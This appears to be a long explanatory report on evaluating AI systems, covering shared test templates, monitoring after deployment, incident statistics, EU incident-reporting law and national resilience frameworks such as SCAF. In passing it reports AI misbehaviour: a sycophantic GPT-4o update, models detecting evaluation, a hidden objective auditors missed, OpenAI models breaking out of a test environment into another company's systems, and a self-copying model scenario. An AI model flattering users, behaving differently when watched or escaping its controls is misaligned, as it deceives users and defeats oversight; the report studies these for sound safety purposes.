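B's assistant does better than A's on both versions, but B's rule is harder to apply. If each bank tested only its own assistant, A would report 94% and B 85%, and A's assistant would look better. The two scores are not comparable, even though the template makes the tests look alike.

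Testing every assistant on every version solves this, but ten banks would need 100 sets of calls. Each bank could instead add the same small set of scenarios to its own, which would take fewer calls. The shared scenarios would support comparisons between banks, and the local ones would inform each bank's decision. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison.

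Templates therefore resolve only part of the dilemma. They are probably more useful for saving design work and reminding a bank of situations it would have forgotten, such as the fraudster's call. Vendors can also tune their products to published templates, which brings back the problem of Goodhart's law, so each bank should keep some of its scenarios private.

### Who pays

Suppose a simulated call takes two people 15 minutes, and two others spend 10 minutes each scoring it. The bank's 200 calls would take about 167 hours of staff time, and 900 calls would take 750 hours, or more than four months of one person's full-time work. Writing the scenarios would take additional time. A large bank could easily spare the staff, but a credit union with 15 employees probably could not. Some of the experts who spoke to Choong and colleagues said that smaller institutions may depend more on vendors,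 so the organisations least able to test a product may also have the least control over it. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may be unable to use CIRCLE on their own.

Public money could cover part of the cost. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), an article from the American National Standards Institute, describes NIST running the evaluation as one benefit of supplying data to the program (AITE). But AITE would not show that employees stop reading after a few lines.

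FRAME would instead charge sponsors for trials, specialised panels and access to its data. Schwartz and Waters promise that sponsors can pose questions and fund studies but will have no say over methods, analysis or publication. This would limit sponsors' influence over the findings more than their influence over which questions are studied. A bank has a reason to fund a study of whether the assistant shortens calls. Customers who receive wrong instructions have a stake in a different study but no budget to fund it, so a public body or a foundation would probably have to.

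Small organisations could also pool their tests. If 12 credit unions with the same assistant each simulated 75 calls, they would have 900 in total. If the assistant gave correct instructions in 92% of those calls, the lower end of the interval for the whole group would be just above 90%. A single credit union with 69 correct calls out of 75, also 92%, would have an interval from 84% to 96%. Pooling would therefore give good evidence about the average credit union at a price each could afford, but a credit union with unusual rules or customers would still need more calls of its own.

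## Monitoring systems after deployment

The credit unions' simulations test one version of the assistant, used by particular employees under that month's rules, however many calls they include. Any of these conditions can change after release. Post-deployment monitoring is the collection of evidence on a system and its effects after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, defines it slightly more narrowly, as any measurement of an AI system, and of the components it directly interacts with, once the system is at least partly in working use. This definition excludes wider economic trends and the spread of AI through society.

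Pre-release testing uses questions and conditions that evaluators choose, whereas monitoring records what happens in use. An audit checks whether a system or organisation meets set criteria, usually at one point in time and often by someone independent. An incident report describes a particular event. The benefits office might test its chatbot in March, mark 300 real answers every month after launch, receive a complaint in June, and hire an auditor in December to check that it did the marking. These boundaries are not settled, and participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

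### Same system, different risk

In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 40,000 answers a year, 1% of them wrongly discouraged eligible people, and one in 20 people who read those answers gave up. In the table, one thing changes at a time and the software stays the same.

| What changes | Faulty answers a year | Readers who give up | Families who lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 1 in 20 | 20 |
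| New users: a charity links to the chatbot, and it gives 60,000 answers | 600 | 1 in 20 | 30 |
| New uses: visitors ask about a grant it handles badly, and the error rate doubles | 800 | 1 in 20 | 40 |
| Reliance: after months of good answers, fewer visitors check | 400 | 1 in 10 | 40 |
| Surroundings: the office closes its telephone line | 400 | 1 in 5 | 80 |

The effects of the charity's link and the closed telephone line multiply, so with both, 120 families would lose out. A monthly accuracy test would detect neither change, because the chatbot's error rate would still be 1%.

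### Updates and drift

The system can change too. A vendor can replace the model behind the chatbot, edit its standing instructions or tighten a filter, and the office may only find out afterwards. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Rao and colleagues include GPT-4o's flattery among the failures they cite.

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because more visitors write in Khmer. In concept drift, the right answer changes. If the income limit for rent assistance rises in January, a chatbot that keeps giving the old limit is immediately wrong.

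The office could look for both kinds of change by asking the chatbot the same 100 questions every month and marking a random sample of its real answers. If both scores fall, the system has probably changed. If only the score on real answers falls, the more likely cause is new kinds of questions, or a new rule missing from the answer key for the fixed questions.

Detecting a small change in the error rate requires marking many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the office would need to mark about 2,300 answers from before the change and 2,300 from after it. At two minutes per answer, a caseworker would need about two weeks to mark each batch.

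### NIST's six categories

For NIST AI 800-4, CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 experts from outside government, and 157 people at an event for NIST's AI consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers that described monitoring in real use or advanced its methods. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

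The categories and obstacles below are NIST's, and the quantities are ones the benefits office could track.

| Category | Measurable quantity | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does it still work as intended? | Share of faulty answers in a marked sample | Correct answers to compare against are late, costly or missing |
| Operations: is the service consistent? | Hours of downtime a month | Logs are scattered across several organisations' systems |
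| Human factors: how do people and the system interact? | Share of visitors who check an answer before acting on it | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones reply |
| Security: can it withstand attack and misuse? | Share of monthly test attacks that extract personal data | A system may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Share of chats that break the vendor's terms of use | Rules differ between places and keep changing |
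| Large-scale impacts: does it help people flourish? | Applications per 1,000 eligible households, by language | Metrics for benefits to people are poorly defined |

The last category does not fit well with NIST's definition of monitoring, which excludes society-wide indicators. The chatbot's logs contain nothing about households that never visit the website, so the office would also need population figures.

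Most of the evidence for these obstacles comes from practitioners' reports. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service, that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that approval for a study of users can take months. NIST did not measure how common these problems are, and it worked from notes and chat logs because it did not record the workshops. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, and security less often. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, but the difference could also reflect who attended the workshops.

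Much of the literature NIST reviewed is also argument, but experiments support some of the concerns. One cited study, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. In an exercise that Shah and colleagues describe, teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model, and the team without access to the training data failed to find it. This supports the complaint that outsiders have too little information, though it is a single exercise and did not involve a product in use. NIST's report is therefore a good list of problems to plan for, but it doesn't show how often monitoring fails.

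### Why incident counts need a denominator

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms that people report

Suppose the benefits office's chatbot becomes much more popular and somewhat safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
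|---|---|---|
| Answers | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Families who lose out | 20 | 40 |
| Share of them who report it | 25% | 25% |
| Reported incidents | 5 | 10 |
| Reported incidents per 10,000 answers | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Reports double while the rate per answer falls by a third. The chatbot has not become more dangerous to each user, as a headline about the doubling would suggest, but twice as many families lose out.

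The office would see only the answers and the reports. If the share of affected families who report harm had fallen from 25% to 10%, the ten reports in the second year would represent 100 families, and the true rate would have risen by two-thirds. The true rate would have fallen only if more than one in six affected families still reported harm. The numbers are also small, so even if the rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the second year about 31% of the time.

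People who give up after a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, so better complaint forms would miss some of them. The office could instead phone a random sample of visitors who agreed to a follow-up call and check whether they were eligible. It might learn more from 200 calls than from a year of complaints, although people who agree to a call may differ from those who do not.

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to a much more serious harm. They estimated how often US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbots encouraged these acts or failed to discourage them.

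| Estimated US conversations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users seek support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the rate fell by nearly half. These estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and they probably overstate the harmful share of ordinary conversations because they rely on OpenAI's tests with especially challenging ones. The direction of these changes is more believable than their estimated levels, but still uncertain. Allowing for rough errors in the estimates, the researchers gave a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the data could not settle the question.

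They call the first pattern "mitigating" and take it to suggest that safeguards are working. But the average rate would also fall if most of the new users were at lower risk, even if the original users were no safer. The benefits office would see the same effect if its new visitors mostly asked about opening hours. Reporting the rate separately for people who ask about eligibility would help distinguish the two explanations.

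### What incident databases can support

Public databases are the main record of AI incidents outside companies. Two prominent ones, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, draw mostly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another, also based on news reports.

News coverage of AI incidents is uneven. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounts for 46.9% of the incidents in the AIAAIC database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organisations. Uneven coverage also makes the databases less useful for comparing countries.

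A single entry can distort the total number of cases in an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm study and counted two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. In the OECD's database, the researchers found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

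Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when researchers compare two years. That is true, but the reporting bias may change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing changes: public attention to AI produces more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting probably dominates. The number of recorded incidents could therefore stay flat while the actual number grows.

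The databases still provide evidence that a kind of failure can happen, a minimum count of known harms, and scenarios for tests. They are less useful for finding causes because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, they mostly hold high-level information that somebody published or volunteered. To find out why an agent deleted a file, for example, an evaluator needs the agent's logs.

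### What EU law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act divides monitoring between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. Article 72, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources.

| Who | Main duties after release | Position on 5 December 2026 |
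|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Follow a monitoring plan (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73) | In force on paper since August, but the high-risk rules they depend on have not started |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor use, tell the provider and authorities about serious risks, and suspend use (Article 26) | Start with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest |
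| Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (Article 55) | Apply |

The articles on monitoring and incidents in the first row probably apply to almost no one yet, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk but not these articles. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Providers and deployers of public authorities' existing systems have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030.

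A serious incident includes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. A wrongful refusal of rent assistance might count as such a breach, but the benefits office could not be sure.

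Providers will have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), explains that the first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The duty to report incidents has already mattered for general-purpose models. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter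 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Few other places have comparable duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found them only in China and the EU as of July 2025. California has since adopted a narrower law for the largest developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and that EU law does not specify how to analyse monitoring data. The public may therefore learn little from the reports.

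### Privacy, and who can see what

To find out whether its chatbot misleads people, the benefits office has to read conversations that contain incomes, addresses and family troubles. Removing names may not be enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can help identify a user. Publishing only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, is a partial remedy. Clio's developers acknowledge that more privacy means less detail, the same trade-off the office faced with its figures on Khmer speakers.

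If the office erases conversations after 30 days and a family loses its home after four months, nobody can check what the chatbot told the family. The office could let visitors save a copy and decide whether to attach it to a complaint. It could also keep a small random sample of conversations for longer, with limited access.

Different organizations also hold the information about how AI is used and the information about its effects. A chatbot developer can count conversations about rent but does not see evictions. Those go through housing courts, which do not see the conversations and rarely ask whether a chatbot was involved. Privacy law and commercial secrecy discourage both from sharing what they know. Stein and colleagues, whose work Rao and colleagues cite, want governments to help connect information about use with incidents and effects.

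Much of the first step would not require personal data. Developers could publish monthly counts of conversations by country and subject, which would supply the denominator. Courts or hospitals could record whether AI played a part in a case. OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent made the self-harm estimate possible, but OpenAI chose what to count and when to publish it. Such figures would be more trustworthy if a regulator could inspect the method, particularly when a company changes how it detects harm.

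### When a result should change something

Participants in NIST's workshops asked who can act on a problem once monitoring finds it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the Code, developers assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The benefits office could give these four responsibilities to its deputy director, the chatbot's manager, an analyst and an internal auditor, respectively. The manager needs the authority to restrict the chatbot without waiting for a meeting, which fits the "off switch" role in NIST's Manage function.

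The office should also decide on its responses before it sees any results. With its 2% limit and a monthly sample of 300 English answers, it might choose these:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven or more faulty answers in the sample | Restrict: send eligibility questions to caseworkers and mark 1,000 more answers |
| Error rate above 2% in the larger sample | Change: correct the chatbot and repeat the release test before restoring it |
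| A visitor receives another applicant's details | Withdraw: switch the chatbot off until the vendor finds and fixes the cause |
| Estimated number of families who lose out exceeds 30 a year | Review whether to keep the chatbot, even if its error rate is within the limit |
| No marked sample for two months | Restrict, as if the chatbot had exceeded the limit |

If the true error rate stayed at 1%, the first rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months, or roughly one every three years. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would detect the rise in the first month about 80% of the time. This trade-off seems reasonable when an alarm means a few days of extra work for caseworkers, but it would be a poor one if every alarm shut the service down. The limit on the number of families covers growth like that in the incident example, where the error rate fell but the harm doubled.

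Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, an outside authority can also act. Paragraph 8 of *Article 73* gives the authority seven days from a provider's report to take appropriate measures. The AI Office can restrict the systems it supervises or have them withdrawn or recalled.

A system can be withdrawn only while someone controls it. One workshop participant described open-weight models, which anyone can download, as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Although the benefits office could switch off its own copy of such a model, the developer could not switch off everyone else's. The developer therefore has to decide what evidence would rule out a release before it publishes the model.

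## Societal capacity: indicators of how well a country can withstand AI risks

Once an open-weight model is public, the people it could harm depend on protections that its developer doesn't control. Suppose criminals use such a model to write emails that trick hospital staff in two countries into giving up their passwords, then lock the hospitals' records and demand a ransom. Hospitals in the first country keep offline copies of their records and treat patients normally again within a day. Those in the second have no copies and turn ambulances away for three weeks, even though the model and its test scores are the same in both countries.

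An assessment of societal capacity tries to measure the difference between those countries before an attack happens. It widens the evaluation from a system's users to everyone the system could affect. Few evaluations covered this layer when Weidinger and colleagues surveyed them in 2023.

### Why limits on capabilities may protect less over time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing AI risk. Capability-modifying interventions change what AI systems can do or who can access them, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes other parts of society to reduce the resulting harm. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

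The case for adaptation runs as follows:

1. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling.
2. More developers will therefore be able to build risky models, and governments cannot realistically oversee them all.
3. Some developers will release models without safeguards. Elsewhere, users will remove the safeguards or thieves will steal the model.
4. Limits on capabilities will therefore protect less over time, and society will need adaptation as well.

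In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

These figures support the argument as it applies to a fixed level of capability. Each year's most advanced models may still come from a few companies that a government can oversee, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on those models may remain workable. Such controls give a country time to prepare. Adaptation can also preserve good uses that a blunt limit would block. For instance, a filter on virology questions hinders medical students as well as terrorists.

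Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The figures below are invented to show how these three forms of adaptation combine in the hospital example.

| Intervention | Example | Before | After |
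|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Hospitals take staff contact details off their websites | 1,000 attacks a year | 800 |
| Defence | Staff confirm each login on a second device | 2% of attacks succeed | 1% |
| Remedy | Hospitals keep offline copies of their records | $5 million of damage per success | $2 million |

Expected damage falls from $100 million a year to $16 million. If a new model then doubled the number of attacks, expected damage would rise to $32 million, still about a third of the original figure. The hospitals would have this protection even if nobody had tested the new model.

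Researchers now widely support building societal resilience to AI risks. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), for example, makes it one of four research areas. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds little concrete research on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Societies can also be slow to act. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

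Another objection is about fairness. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who have to live with it. In the example, hospitals pay for the offline copies while the model's developer pays nothing. That is a good reason to argue about who should pay, but the hospitals still need the copies.

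### Concepts from disaster research

Disaster researchers have long tried to assess in advance how well a town would cope with a flood. *Vulnerability* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to hazards.

In *Top-down assessment of disaster resilience*, Parsons, Glavac and colleagues (2016) designed an index of resilience to natural hazards in Australia. They define coping capacity as the means by which people or organisations use available resources, skills and opportunities to face adverse consequences, and adaptive capacity as the arrangements and processes that let them adjust through learning, adaptation and transformation. They write that resilience and vulnerability are related but not opposites. For example, a city of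 crumbling houses on a fault line is vulnerable to earthquakes even if it has an excellent rescue service.

Coping and adapting can conflict. A hospital that restores its old software as fast as possible after a cyberattack is coping well, but it also restores the weakness that let the attackers in. Protecting one group can also harm another. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience requires balancing the capacities to cope, adapt, and transform* gives the example of flood defences that protect one part of a city but send more water to people downstream. Something similar could happen if large hospitals hired most of a country's security specialists and left small hospitals without any.

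### SCAF's two steps and three categories

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) at Oxford University, GitHub, Microsoft and the UK's AI Security Institute developed the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (SCAF) to apply these concepts to advanced AI. Assessors first define the outcome of interest, such as resilience to a particular kind of attack, and the constructs that probably influence it. They then choose measurable indicators to represent those constructs.

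SCAF has three categories:

- **Vulnerability** covers structural and background conditions that make a society more susceptible to the risk.
- **Coping capacity** covers the resources and systems already in place to absorb a shock, respond to it and recover in its immediate aftermath.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies and other measures to reduce, plan for and adjust to risks over the medium to long term.

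Some researchers treat transformative capacity, the ability to change a system fundamentally, as a separate category, but Gandhi and colleagues place it within adaptive capacity. The workshop version of *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* had divided the subject into vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential.

The prototype covers two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. These are some of its indicators:

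| | Cyber risks | Chemical and biological risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people who are online or bank online; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; population density; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software fixes | Emergency services; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders; systems for detecting outbreaks |
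| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; standards for critical infrastructure; AI literacy | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term emergency planning; citizens' preparedness |
| Transformative part of adaptive capacity | AI tools that find and fix weaknesses on a large scale | AI-enabled monitoring and early warning |

Three further sets of vulnerability indicators apply to both risks: economic development, state capacity, and democracy and peace. An assessor could get the data from officials, outside experts, published statistics or a mixture. The result could be a set of scores or a label such as "high readiness".

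Apart from AI literacy and the transformative row, almost nothing in the table is specific to AI. This is partly a strength, because a hospital needs offline copies of its data whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email. But these indicators cannot show which weaknesses AI makes worse. If AI cut the time between a break-in and a locked database from two days to ten minutes, a response team that worked office hours would become much less useful, even though the number of security professionals had not changed. *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026), from GCSCC, a research centre at Oxford, covers AI more directly, including whether national incident response plans take AI risks into account.

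Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as illustrative and want later work to justify the selection.

### Where do hospital beds belong?

SCAF lists hospital beds per person under vulnerability, because a health system's normal capacity is a background condition. It lists emergency services and stockpiles of medicines under coping capacity, although victims of a gas attack would need beds as urgently as medicines.

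The disaster literature tends to support the other choice. UNDRR refers readers to "capacity" and "coping capacity" for positive factors that help people cope. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, adds that coping capacity requires resources and good management in normal times as well as during disasters, a description that fits hospital beds well.

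Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and considered avoiding it by defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur without any meaningful response from society. Suppose a gas attack would kill 300 people without treatment, but 60 with the country's present hospitals. Under this definition, vulnerability is 300 deaths and the response prevents 240, so hospital beds clearly belong with the response.

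They rejected the definition because it would be hard to apply. Nobody can observe a country that makes no response, so an assessor would have to estimate the 300 deaths with a model. It is also unclear what "no response" would exclude, such as whether neighbours could still carry victims out of a building. Rejecting the definition was reasonable for a framework that has to rely on public statistics.

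A more practical solution would be to measure total hospital beds as an indicator of ordinary healthcare, and free beds as a better indicator of how many victims the country could admit immediately. A country with 4 beds per 1,000 people and 95% occupancy has 0.2 free beds per 1,000, while a country with 3 beds per 1,000 and 80% occupancy has 0.6.

The classification matters if each category gets a score, but makes little difference if a government only wants a list of weaknesses. With scores, a country that added beds would look less vulnerable, and one that bought medicines would look better at coping, even if both saved the same number of lives. An indicator that appears in two categories would also count twice. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures into four functions (resist, absorb, recover and adapt) and accept that one measure can serve several of them. To avoid double counting,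 an assessor could record each indicator once and tag it with every function it serves.

### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the prototype on Australia, partly because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They used government publications, academic studies and international indices. The 2021 Global Health Security Index was especially useful for biological risks because its component scores are public. They found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail. The table gives some of the results, with percentage scores and world rankings from the health security index.

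| | Chemical and biological risks | Cyber risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 72.2% for health system capacity (5th), but 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees reported attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | 82.2% for surveillance and reporting (2nd); 61.1% for the health supply chain, including stockpiles (15th) | 1.8 million software developers on GitHub (19th in the world); a national response centre open day and night |
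| Adaptive capacity | 50% for oversight of risky research and a culture of responsible science (2nd), but no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | Top tier of an international cybersecurity index, but only 15% of government entities met required practices in 2024 |

A high rank can simply mean that most other countries do worse. Australia ranks second for its handling of risky research, but it scores only 50% and lacks a basic check on DNA sales. Its health system capacity ranks fifth in the world, although it has far fewer hospital beds per person than the OECD average. The bed figures for Australia and the OECD come from different sources, which may count beds differently.

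Some of the proxy indicators are weak. The GitHub figure counts people who write software, many of whom know little about stopping an attack. A high rate of reported cyberattacks could mean Australian businesses suffer more attacks or notice more of them. The evidence on training includes a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two of which had practised for a chemical or biological incident in the previous year. One entry gives a national response plan a B-minus against a NATO standard and attributes the grade only to "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's language model. The same 100% score for risk communication appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so a total would have counted it twice.

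Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia may have room to improve its health stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of purchases and training for chemical and biological incidents, its government's cybersecurity practices, and its cybersecurity workforce. The finding on government practices is the most convincing because an assessor can tell that 15% compliance with the requirements is poor without data from other countries.

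They did not attempt a total score, since the exercise was meant to reveal practical problems. The main problem was the lack of a baseline, as they had neither defined an adequate level of resilience nor collected comparable data from other countries. A health minister cannot tell from a supply chain score of 61.1% whether the country has enough medicine for 1,000 victims or 100,000. To answer that, someone would have to choose an attack to prepare for and count the doses.

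A national figure can also hide large differences within a country. *Disaster resilience in Australia*, which covers natural hazards, reports results by area. About 32% of Australians live in areas with high capacity for disaster resilience and 52% in areas with moderate capacity, which leaves 3.8 million people in neither group. SCAF's concepts could apply to regions or cities, but many of the statistics used in the trial exist only for the whole country.

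The trial also shows how an indicator can miss a danger the assessors know about. Gandhi and colleagues describe, as background, a faulty update from the US company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police and cost more than A$1 billion. The prototype measures reliance on digital services by how many people use the internet and online banking. Those figures don't reflect how many security suppliers the country's banks depend on.

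### Release decisions and public planning

Gandhi and colleagues propose that developers use SCAF before release to decide which risks to test for and how strict their safeguards should be in each country. A developer could make its model refuse more requests in a country with weak cyber defences. In a resilient country, a model with some hacking ability might be a lower priority.

This proposal has a serious difficulty with cyberattacks, because they can cross borders. A person in a well-defended country can use a model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one. If safeguards depended on the user's location, this attacker would face the weaker ones. Stricter refusals in poorly defended countries could also block the security staff there who most need help. The developer of an open-weight model cannot vary safeguards by country, so it would have to consider the least prepared country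 the model could affect.

The proposal would work better for harms that mainly affect the user, such as over-reliance on AI or gradual loss of skills. SCAF does not yet cover these harms, although Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding them.

SCAF is more promising for public planning. A government can use it to review its preparedness, direct money to weak areas and find out which data are missing. The government can then buy medicines or require DNA sellers to screen orders without needing a total score or cooperation from AI developers. Choosing the risks still involves value judgements, and Gandhi and colleagues want affected communities to take part. They call SCAF a preliminary input to wider assessments. It describes one point in time, whereas resilience keeps changing. There is also still little evidence on which conditions cause or prevent harm from AI.

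### Loss of control

SCAF leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but judged that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were underdeveloped. The omission has been harder to accept since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a slower form of the risk, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. They suggest limits on automation in high-stakes roles (avoidance), human review and protection for whistleblowers (defence), and powers to remove harmful AI decision-makers (remedy). An assessor could turn these into indicators by checking which countries have such laws. It would be harder to measure whether human reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with the AI.

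Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start from crises instead of general conditions. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, for example, they would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. Their scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. Within each class, they choose three two-way distinctions, such as intended or unintended, and aim for one scenario for each of the eight combinations.

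For each scenario, raters judge whether a government capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects. The ratings are not combined into a total score, but a government can apply its own rule to them, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing serious side effects.

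In a pilot, the researchers themselves rated 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each one once or twice. They judged that 12 of the 13 had no substitute in the most demanding loss-of-control scenario. If that is right, an average could be dangerously misleading, because a government with 11 of those 12 capabilities would score 92% and still fail. The researchers do not put much weight on these early ratings.

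This method partly avoids SCAF's baseline problem, since a government can check whether an agency has the power to order a shutdown without comparing itself with other countries. But the real crisis may not resemble any of the scenarios. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of national risks, but the country had not planned for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. General resources such as spare hospital beds are useful in many unforeseen crises, so a government has reason to use both methods.

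### From countries to companies

Simons and colleagues adapted SCAF to companies that deploy AI agents. They assess how a company's decisions add to society's vulnerability or improve its ability to cope and adapt. They began with the measures that a 2026 risk profile for AI agents treats as high priority, grouped them by category, and added two indicators where coverage was limited.

| Category | Indicators | Examples |
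|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | How widely the company deploys agents; how much they may do without approval |
| Coping capacity | 4 | Ways to stop an agent; logs of its actions; repair of harm |
| Adaptive capacity | 8, including 2 transformative | Outside red teaming; public incident reports; security tools for others |

The method was tested on 21 of Microsoft's public documents. Relevant passages were found using 306 keywords, and 142 passages were kept. Coverage was strongest where resilience fitted the company's product strategy, as with security products and identity controls for agents. It was weaker for commitments that could conflict with commercial interests, including emergency shutdown, fixed limits on risk, and remedies for people harmed.

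The documents show what Microsoft discloses, which may be more or less than what it does, so the results are not a score for the company. Simons and colleagues have also not yet tested whether independent readers would classify the passages the same way. The problem with hospital beds recurs too, because their definitions give acceptable-use policies as an example of adaptive capacity, but the indicator for limits on use is under vulnerability.

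Work at the country level has continued separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, sets out 130 detailed indicators of how ready governments are to deal with risks from the most advanced AI.

Simons and colleagues suggest using incident databases to check whether companies that cover more of their indicators have fewer or less severe incidents with agents. Such a study would need to account for differences in reporting. A company that published all its incidents would do well on the disclosure indicator but could look more dangerous than a competitor that published none.

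## Whether readiness indices predict outcomes, and how to combine them with system tests

Several organisations publish scores for how ready countries are for AI. Most of these scores mainly measure how well a country can use AI, which is different from how well it can withstand harm from AI. This difference matters if a government uses one of them because it lacks time for an assessment like SCAF, which has separate indicators of vulnerability, coping and adaptation.

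Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, calls the capacity to adopt AI "readiness" and the capacity to adapt to its effects "preparedness". A country with fast networks and a skilled civil service could put AI into every hospital within a year. If those hospitals kept no offline records, the country would be very ready to adopt AI but badly prepared for its effects.

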